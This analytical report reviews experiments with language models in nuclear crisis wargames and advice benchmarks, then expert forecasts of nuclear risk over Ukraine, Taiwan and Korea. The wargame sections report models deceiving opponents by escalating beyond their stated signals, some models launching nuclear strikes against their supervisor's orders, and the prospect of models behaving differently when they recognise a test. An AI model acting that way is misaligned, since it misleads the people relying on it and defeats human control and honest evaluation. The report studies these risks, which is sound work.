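Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Nine games had no deadline and 12 had a stated one. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline at turn 20, it held back for 18 turns, often threatening more than it did. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and predicted another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them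 into strategic nuclear war.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways that might make a player more aggressive. One was about the survival of the regime and another about fear of a first strike. Analysts of early warning worry about too little time to decide, but the models had as long as they needed for each decision. They instead faced a known deadline, when a side that was still behind would lose. The closest real case is a leader who expects to lose a war by a certain date, a little like the China teams in the CSIS–MIT games when their invasion was failing.

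None of the three models chose any of the list's eight options for giving ground during the tournament. These ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. When they de-escalated, they used less violence but did not offer the other side anything.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those at the level of tactical use. Claude also misled its opponents. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the range it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, so an opponent that relied on its record at low levels would have been unprepared.

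The game's design encouraged some of this behaviour. Every game had a winner, most of them by knockout, and a model that settled for a compromise would not have won. In at least one scenario, the attacker was told that "this opportunity may not come again". Each pair of rivals met only six times, and accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so luck probably decided some of them. The finding that all three models readily used nuclear weapons under these rules is more reliable than their ranking.

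### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models on short questions about real countries. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that, according to Rivera and colleagues, works on military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The other 75 covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and whether to stop another country from building them. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

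In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one version, Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal, and some people were calling for a high-yield nuclear strike. Gemini rejected a first strike as disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat to make China stop.

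The nuclear-option rate is the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Nuclear-option rate | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 23% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 15% | 47% |
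| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 13% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 10% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 8% | 49% |

Almost all the nuclear answers were threats, so these models avoided using nuclear weapons much more consistently than those in Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues still worry that software so ready to suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. GLM and ERNIE are both Chinese but fall at opposite ends of the range, so the developer's country does not explain the differences between models.

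All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question, an officer who asks once will probably not see that answer. But if five officers each ask separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will see it, and that officer may not know that others got different advice.

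Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily safe.

A model's advice on escalation was also a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against arms control agreements in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini did so in about 70% of theirs. Every model advised countries against building their own nuclear weapons in about 99% of answers or more. Testing a model only on crises would not show whether it advises against the agreements meant to prevent them.

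### What the country differences mean

Changing only the name of the country made a large difference to the nuclear-option rate. The table shows the rate for Russia, North Korea, China and the United States.

| Country the model advised | Average of all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% (Llama) | 12.6% (GLM) |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% (ERNIE) | 19.6% (GLM) |
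| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% (Llama) | 28.1% (GLM) |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% (Claude) | 55.0% (GLM) |

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, while Claude did so most often for Pakistan. France's average was almost the same as Russia's, and Britain's was slightly higher than China's, so the models don't simply link nuclear threats with rivals of the West.

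The experiment cannot establish that the result for North Korea is a bias. The scenarios were identical apart from the country's name, so the name caused the difference. But the name also gives a model information about the country's arsenal, allies and doctrine, which a good human adviser would use too. For example, North Korean law allows nuclear use against an imminent conventional attack, while China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that pledge.

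Researchers cannot tell sound strategic reasoning from a stereotype without knowing how much the advice ought to differ, and Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers for comparison. If experienced strategists recommended nuclear options to North Korea 30% of the time, the models' average would look reasonable, but if the figure were 15%, most of the models would look too quick to threaten. Experts might also disagree so much that their average would not be a useful standard.

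These percentages are averages over general scenarios with different countries inserted. Like wargame results, they do not show how likely a crisis is, so they can't be used to rank the dangers in Ukraine, Korea and Taiwan.

The rates could matter if military staff used a model to predict an enemy's behaviour. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark tested advice to North Korea, not predictions about it, but a model might draw on the same associations for both. It might then predict nuclear threats from Kim too often, which would make a pre-emptive strike under Kill Chain look more justified to a South Korean officer using it.

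### How prompts and options change the answers

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that simple changes can make a model less aggressive. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training. They then changed its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added short instructions to the prompt.

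| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across ten simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

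That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small model. The score also measured only escalation, not whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that surrendered immediately would have scored very well. If 50 words can make a model more cautious, other words can probably make it more aggressive. In the benchmark, sentences that described a threat to national survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4, and did not significantly lower the rate for any model. An officer who believes the country's survival is at stake would naturally write something similar.

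The language a model reasons in can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians and said the country's leaders expected to win. Even when its side was certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones.

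Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93% when the model reasoned in English and was 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, although it did not mention nuclear weapons. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The experiment did not include Russian, Chinese or Korean, which staffs in Moscow, Beijing, Seoul and Pyongyang would probably use.

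The list of permitted answers also affects the results. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts and let the models reject all the options and propose something else. The models did so in 19% of the escalation answers and 14 of the 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not include. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control may therefore have come from having to choose between yes and no.

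Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Advise a country that can win a board game with a nuclear strike and faces no retaliation | Launched in 100% of English runs |
| Lead a superpower in a crisis with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use in every game |
| Lead a superpower in a crisis without a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
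| Choose one of five options in an expert-written scenario | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |

GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use varied with the test, so none of these figures is its true rate. It used nuclear weapons most often when the rules rewarded winning and removed the penalty for a strike, and least often when the question described a political crisis and offered four other options. A government that wanted to know how a model would behave in its own command centre would have to test it there, with the actual instructions, documents and software.

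### More realistic Taiwan simulations

Leo Keay, who wrote the RUSI essay, thinks that abstract games like Payne's reveal little about how a real war would escalate. Keay gave the model background material and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. The Taiwan simulations are set in 2030 and focus on American nuclear strategy.

In these simulations, a state usually used nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the war in the region, before its own survival was in danger. The strikes tended to be limited and aimed at military targets, and they did not usually lead to all-out nuclear war. They rarely brought a clear victory, and most runs ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage.

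If this is right, the dangerous moment would come when one side's fleet or landing force was failing, and anyone waiting for signs that the Chinese government was about to collapse would wait too long. The finding that nuclear war often stayed limited is more optimistic than the results of the CSIS–MIT games.

Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people and presents this as corroboration. But the model's instructions included lessons from wargames, so the agreement may partly reflect that material. The essay also gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether "usually" means 60% of the runs or 95%. Repeating the simulations without the wargame material would test whether nuclear use still began at the same point.

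### What the studies show about AI advisers

The most likely use of such a model in a crisis is as an adviser, and the studies give reasons for caution. The same model can recommend a nuclear threat in one run and a conventional response in the next. Its advice can also change with small differences in wording or with the language in which it reasons. The officer who reads the answer would normally not see this variation. Peters's imagined model puts the risk of a Chinese nuclear strike at 12%, but a real one might give 5% or 25% if someone worded the question differently.

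A staff could address some of these problems by asking the model the same question many times, changing the order of the options and reporting how often each answer came up. It could add a version with calmer wording and let the model reject every option. These steps would reveal unstable advice, but a model can also be consistently wrong. The steps take time, and a staff that turned to AI because it was in a hurry might skip them.

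None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice would change a human leader's decision. People might ignore a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, give it too much weight because of automation bias, or use it to support what they already wanted to do. Jensen and colleagues list this as a subject for future research. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues, which had 115 human teams, could be adapted to test this by giving only some teams a model's recommendation.

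### Why the results do not predict what governments would do

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models and very little about human leaders. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a limited strike. Models also learn from public statements, in which governments exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

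This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. It also does not explain why models presumably trained on many of the same books behave so differently. Later training probably matters too. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

Human leaders also have reasons for restraint that the models lack. Putin, Xi and Kim could die in a nuclear war, along with their families. They depend on officers who might refuse an order and on allies who might abandon them. They can also withdraw, as Russia did from Kherson. The models in Payne's games could also withdraw but never did.

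Russia has gone through five major shocks in the Ukraine war without using a nuclear weapon, so the historical record also looks very different from the tournament. The comparison is rough because the tournament began with a nuclear crisis and most of those shocks were less severe. It still suggests that the models are much more willing than real leaders to use nuclear weapons.

Payne also raises the possibility that the taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks, because history contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. That argument is stronger for an all-out nuclear war, which might leave few people to study it, than for a single tactical strike, which historians would have recorded. But no nuclear-armed great power has yet faced a crushing defeat by another, so there is little historical evidence about the situation that most often led GPT-5.2 to escalate.

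### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones. Jensen and colleagues collected answers between July and October 2026 from versions that were no longer the newest even then. The most recent models in the four 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are several releases old.

The older results do not show that newer models are reliably more restrained. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in the 2024 simulations. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including some built for longer reasoning. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. In the board game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when the two sides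 were level or its own was ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when a strike was the only way to win. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10% of runs when a strike was the only way to win.

More capable models may also be harder to test, because they could be better at recognising an exercise and might then behave differently. Researchers can still repeat earlier tests. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and answers, so a defence ministry could run the same 76 escalation scenarios on the model its staff uses today and compare the results.

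## Expert forecasts and rankings of the three conflicts

Wargames and tests of language models cannot provide probabilities of nuclear war, so researchers have to ask people to estimate them. Forecasters consider nuclear war unlikely in all three conflicts, but they disagree so much about how unlikely that their estimates do not produce a reliable ranking.

Governments act on such estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, explaining why Washington hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 15% was extremely serious.

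### How forecasters arrive at a number

Forecasting studies often survey both subject experts, who know the weapons and the countries, and superforecasters, who did better than experts and intelligence analysts in earlier prediction tournaments. Each person gives a probability for a defined event, usually by a fixed date, and the researchers combine the answers.

The method of combining forecasts matters a great deal when they are far apart. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war at 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 7%, the median (the middle answer) is 0.5%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 1%. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also gives extra weight to people whose past predictions were accurate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024).

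A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence of skill at predicting nuclear war. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, note that most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from predictions one to six months ahead, while they asked about 2030 and 2045. To get an earlier check, they also had participants predict the other experts' answers. This rewards participants for knowing what the other experts think, which helps only if those experts are right.

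### A model of a US–China nuclear exchange

*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) contains the most detailed forecast for any of the three conflicts. The PAX sapiens foundation, its Open Nuclear Network and the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, brought together 20 experts and forecasters for two workshops. Participants were trained in forecasting and submitted their answers anonymously. The team combined the answers using an equally weighted geometric mean.

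The panel's combined estimate of the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030 was 1.3%. Members then voted that deploying American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific would raise that risk the most. Finally, they estimated how likely various crises were and how likely each was to lead to such a deployment.

The team put these estimates into a Bayesian network, a model of linked conditional probabilities. If a user assumes one event has happened, the model updates the chances of the events that depend on it. The table shows the results. The panel gave an 11% chance of a large military conflict over Taiwan and, if one occurred, a 36% chance that China would gain control of the island.

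| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of a US nuclear deployment if it happens | Chance of a US–China nuclear exchange if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks Taiwan and gains control | about 4% | 38% | 2.0% |
| China attacks Taiwan and does not gain control | about 7% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Conflict between the Koreas with at least 100 deaths | 9.2% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Japan fights North Korea or China, at least 100 deaths | 4% | 12% | 1.4% |
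| China fights the Philippines, at least 100 deaths | 11% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| China drives a rival from a South China Sea outpost | 15% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China drops its no-first-use pledge | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China or the United States resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China fights India, at least 1,000 deaths | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

If a given crisis does not happen, the model gives a 3.8% chance of a deployment and a 1.2% chance of an exchange.

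### Testing the model with arithmetic

The last column depends entirely on the one before it. The model puts the chance of an exchange at 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it does not. If *d* is the chance of a deployment, then:

chance of an exchange = *d* × 3.4% + (1 − *d*) × 1.1%

For a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, this gives 0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1 = 2.0%. The formula also reproduces the other results, apart from rounding differences of 0.1 points. It works because every crisis in the model leads to a deployment, and only a deployment changes the chance of an exchange, as a diagram in the technical appendix shows.

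In the model, crises therefore raise the nuclear risk only through American nuclear deployments. If China invaded Taiwan and the United States sent no nuclear weapons to the region, the modeled chance of a nuclear exchange would be 1.1%, the same as without an invasion. That is hard to believe, because American conventional strikes on DF-26 launchers or Chinese missile submarines could cause escalation without a nuclear deployment.

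In the model, a successful invasion is also more dangerous than a failed one, but in the CSIS–MIT wargames the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing. The model includes America's reaction to losing Taiwan but cannot represent Chinese leaders' desperation.

Hu and colleagues call Taiwan the most volatile pathway to nuclear escalation, but a Taiwan war accounts for only about a seventh of their 1.3% total. Its contribution is 0.11 × (0.36 × 2.0 + 0.64 × 1.5), or about 0.18 percentage points. If such a war instead carried a 10% chance of a nuclear exchange, it would contribute 1.1 points by itself. Games do not measure probabilities, but 10% is not an extreme assumption, since three of the 15 CSIS–MIT runs ended in what the designers called a nuclear holocaust.

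The 1.3% may still be a reasonable overall estimate. The panel gave it before building the network, so members could consider any route to nuclear war. The way the model divides that risk among the crises is much less convincing.

The gap between Taiwan and Korea is also smaller than one table in the study suggests. The table gives a 38% chance of a US nuclear deployment in a Taiwan war, but only if China gains control. Averaged across both outcomes, the chance is about 23%, compared with 19% for a Korean conflict. The chance of a US–China exchange is then about 1.7% after a Taiwan war and 1.6% after a Korean one.

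The model treats each crisis separately, so it cannot show what would happen if wars in Taiwan and Korea overlapped. For the same reason, its estimate of the overall chance of an American deployment varies from 3.9% to 6% depending on the crisis being modeled, although the event is the same. Hu and colleagues warn that simultaneous crises could be more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. They also say the model's results are meant for comparing pathways and should not be treated as standalone estimates.

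AI is not a variable in the model. The study also leaves out cyber operations, attacks on leaders and early-warning failures, which are among the routes through which AI could matter most. Some panel members may have considered AI when they gave the 1.3% figure, but nobody can tell how much it affected that figure.

The study covers only nuclear exchanges between the United States and China, so it omits any Russian nuclear use and any North Korean strike on South Korea, Japan or the United States. The 1.6% is therefore the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange after a Korean conflict. The chance that Kim Jong Un would use a nuclear weapon could be much higher.

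### A survey that covers all three conflicts

Williams and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, ran a broader survey. Between March and August 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a "nuclear catastrophe" by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median estimate was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

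Participants also estimated how likely several conflicts were to occur before 2030, and how their forecast of a catastrophe would change if they knew a given conflict would happen. In the table, 3× means the forecast would triple.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on catastrophe forecast, experts | Effect on catastrophe forecast, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
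| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3× | 1.9× |
| Russia fights a NATO member other than the United States | 10% | 5.5% | 3× | 1.9× |
| China fights the United States | 10% | 6% | 1.8× | 2× |
| North Korea fights South Korea | 8% | 3.3% | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Russia fights the United States | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1× | 2.8× |
| North Korea fights the United States | 4% | 2% | 1.7× | 2× |

All of these except the invasion of Taiwan required more than 500 deaths in one calendar year.

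The experts thought a war with Russia would increase the risk most, but that an invasion of Taiwan was much more likely. Multiplying the chance of each conflict by the increase in risk it would bring gives a rough ranking. Using the experts' medians, an invasion of Taiwan scores 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.33, a war between Russia and a European or Canadian NATO member 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, and a war between the Koreas 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.05. The superforecasters' answers produce the same order.

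Participants ranked the conflicts differently when asked more directly to divide 100% among the rivalries that might be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened. Russia and NATO received the largest average share, though the shares were fairly even. Among experts who had not chosen to answer questions about the region concerned, the median share was 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for Korea and 10% for China and the United States. Korea thus moved from last place to joint first in this group.

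This may be partly because the direct question covers the period to 2045, while the conflict questions stop at 2030. All 110 experts answered the question about causes, but only 36 estimated how an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk. A respondent who learns that China will invade Taiwan might also raise the forecast because the invasion suggests that the world has become more dangerous in general.

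Specialists may also see their own region differently. Experts who chose the Korean questions gave Korea a median share of 28%, compared with 20% among the rest. This was the only statistically significant difference of this kind. These experts may know something others miss, or people who worry about Korea may be more likely to study it. The sample also had few participants from East Asia or Eastern Europe, the regions at the center of the three conflicts.

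### Other surveys and platforms

More recent surveys tend to cover fighting, not nuclear use. In November 2025, about 620 officials, foreign-policy experts and academics rated 30 possible conflicts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (Stares 2025, *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*). They thought the war in Ukraine was likely to intensify in 2026. They gave a "moderate" rating, defined as an even chance, to three other events: a severe Taiwan crisis, armed clashes between Russia and NATO members, and an armed confrontation after new North Korean nuclear tests.

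The moderate ratings are hard to take literally. If the three events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one during 2026 would be 88%. Respondents had only three categories, so many may have used the middle one to mean "possible". About 4% of the 15,000 people who received the survey answered it, and they may have been more worried than the rest.

Forecasting platforms publish precise probabilities, but for short periods. In mid-October 2025, Metaculus put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine before 2026 at 0.1%. At a constant rate, that would be about 0.5% a year. But 0.1% is the lowest forecast the site accepts, so the forecasters may have thought the true chance was lower. The forecast predates the heavy Russian losses and nuclear threats of late 2026, so it is a poor guide to the current risk.

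| Event | Period | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear exchange | Before 2030 | 20 experts and forecasters (Hu and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine | Mid-October to December 2025 | Metaculus forecasters | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people anywhere | By 2045 | 110 experts; 41 superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | 5%; 1% |
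| Large military conflict over Taiwan | By 2030 | Hu and colleagues' panel | 11% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | Experts; superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | 25%; 19% |
| Korean conflict, at least 100 deaths | By 2030 | Hu and colleagues' panel | 9.2% |
| Korean conflict, more than 500 deaths in a year | Before 2030 | Experts; superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | 8%; 3.3% |
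| Russia fights a NATO member other than the United States, more than 500 deaths in a year | Before 2030 | Experts; superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | 10%; 5.5% |
| Armed clashes between Russia and NATO members | 2026 | About 620 respondents (Stares) | "Even chance" |

Only the first three rows concern nuclear use, and they describe different events. A single tactical strike on a Ukrainian airfield would count in the second row but not in the third, because it would not kill 10 million people. The first row covers several years and the second less than three months. Dividing each of these two forecasts by the length of its period would put Ukraine slightly ahead of US–China, at about 0.5% a year against 0.3%, but that order could just reflect the lowest forecast Metaculus allows.

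The estimates of the likelihood of war are easier to compare. The two figures for Korea are close, at least among the experts. The two figures for Taiwan differ by more than half. The newer study covers a slightly shorter period, but that explains only part of the gap.

### Why experts disagree so widely

The table has no figure for North Korean nuclear use, but the Carnegie Endowment study covered it. That study is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the three conflicts. In 2024 its researchers held separate one-day workshops on North Korea, Russia and China, each with 12 to 14 people, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. Each group considered four crises set in 2029, and every crisis in all three workshops began with 25 deaths.

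Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would cross a series of thresholds:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary (North Korea, Russia or China) puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary attacks a US state with nuclear weapons.

They could also estimate the chance of skipping thresholds, for example by going straight from an alert to an attack on a US state.

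The researchers could not determine whether a crisis with North Korea was more likely to escalate than one with China or Russia, because estimates within each group varied by many orders of magnitude and no difference between the countries came close to statistical significance. In one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest estimates of an attack on a US state differed by a factor of about 100 billion billion.

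Much of this spread comes from multiplying small probabilities. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance, their estimates for the whole sequence are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement overall. Differences between such small estimates may mean little, since both people think the event almost certainly won't happen. But participants also disagreed about nuclear use in the region, which requires fewer steps.

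Subject experts' answers varied about as widely as forecasters' did. For each crisis, participants named at least five different sequences of events as the most likely path to an attack on a US state, and most were very confident in their own answer.

Participants agreed more about what might happen after the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of the answers, they ranked the adversary's regional strike as the most likely end point of a nuclear war and an attack on a US state as the least likely. The China workshop had the smallest share of these optimistic answers. The study defined nuclear use broadly enough to include a test explosion over international waters. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely form of first use, and that the United States probably would not respond to one with a nuclear explosion of its own.

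The estimates also implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 more people would have died by then. Alerts may therefore come before either government considers the crisis a war, in which case officers on the other side would have little fighting to help them interpret the alert.

### Ranking war, nuclear use and scale separately

Much of the confusion about which conflict is most dangerous comes from combining the chance of war, the chance of nuclear use once war has begun, and the number of people who would die.

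Ukraine ranks first on the chance of war because the war is already under way, and it may continue for some time. *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%* (Mann, 2026) reports that on 5 November the betting market Polymarket put the chance of a ceasefire by the end of 2027 at about 44%, nine points lower than a day earlier. These odds don't measure nuclear risk, but a longer war gives Russia more chances to suffer the kind of defeat that might lead to nuclear use. Both forecasting studies rate a Taiwan war as more likely than a Korean one, though Hu and colleagues rate it only slightly more likely.

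The ranking of the three conflicts is much less clear for nuclear use once war has begun. Participants in the Carnegie workshops expected the conventional balance in 2029 to favour NATO over Russia and the US–South Korean alliance over North Korea, so Russia and North Korea might rely more on nuclear weapons. Some expected the balance around China to shift in its favour, which would reduce its need for nuclear weapons. Participants also tended to see China as more cautious. This reasoning implies that Russia and North Korea are more likely than China to use nuclear weapons, but the workshops' probability estimates varied too widely to confirm it. The reasoning would also no longer apply to China if an invasion of Taiwan were failing.

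Russia ranks first on scale because its arsenal is far larger than China's or North Korea's. The forecasts don't fully reflect this difference because, under the threshold Williams and colleagues used, a Korean war that killed 12 million people would count the same as a Russian–American war that killed hundreds of millions. Even a small number of warheads could kill millions around Seoul, which may be why many experts gave Korea as large a share of the catastrophe risk as Russia and NATO.

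Some analysts rank the conflicts by their potential to start a world war. Farley (2026), in *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027*, puts Taiwan first on a list that also includes the Baltic and Northeast Asia. Farley sees no obvious reason to expect a Chinese attack in 2027, but the conflict with Iran has drawn American forces and missiles away from Asia, and a war between the United States and China would be almost impossible to contain. The ranking depends heavily on how far a war might spread, so it is little help in judging whether Xi would use a nuclear weapon before Putin or Kim.

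### Where AI enters the comparison

The surveys provide only indirect evidence about AI. Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly assess the risks of AI in NC3 and stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 7%. Experts expected about the same reduction from fail-safe reviews and a slightly larger one (25%) from a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. They gave the AI policy a 20% chance of adoption, while superforecasters gave it 9%.

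The experts appear to regard AI in NC3 as a substantial source of risk, but not the main one. Their answer cannot be used to rank the three conflicts, because participants estimated the policy's effect on nuclear catastrophe worldwide. The policy would also not cover North Korea or any AI in conventional targeting, including the software that South Korea might use to find launchers.

Two other answers count against the more alarming versions of the theory that better tracking could push states towards a first strike. The median participant would not change their forecast of a catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect, and greater entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces was associated with only a small increase in risk. However, the submarine question does not cover North Korea's main problem, the survival of its launchers on land.

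Forecasters also disagree about how likely a state is to launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack, the route to nuclear war on which AI might matter most. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of such a launch before 2030 at 1.3%, slightly above the 1.0% for an intentional attack based on accurate information. Superforecasters put the mistaken launch at 0.1% and the intentional attack at 0.5%. In an earlier project on the risk in 2022, professional forecasters at Metaculus considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation. If the superforecasters are right, better warning software would prevent relatively few nuclear wars, and leaders' deliberate choices deserve more attention.

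It is also difficult to compare the overall AI danger in the three conflicts because governments publish so little, but partial comparisons are possible for each way AI could cause escalation. The reasoning in Chernavskikh and Palayer's SIPRI paper suggests that the risk of rushed launch decisions would be greatest in a confrontation between Russia and NATO, and that fear of a disarming strike would be greatest in Korea because the North's arsenal is small. Faster targeting is probably most dangerous in a war over Taiwan, where American planners would have the strongest military reasons to attack missiles and radars that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.
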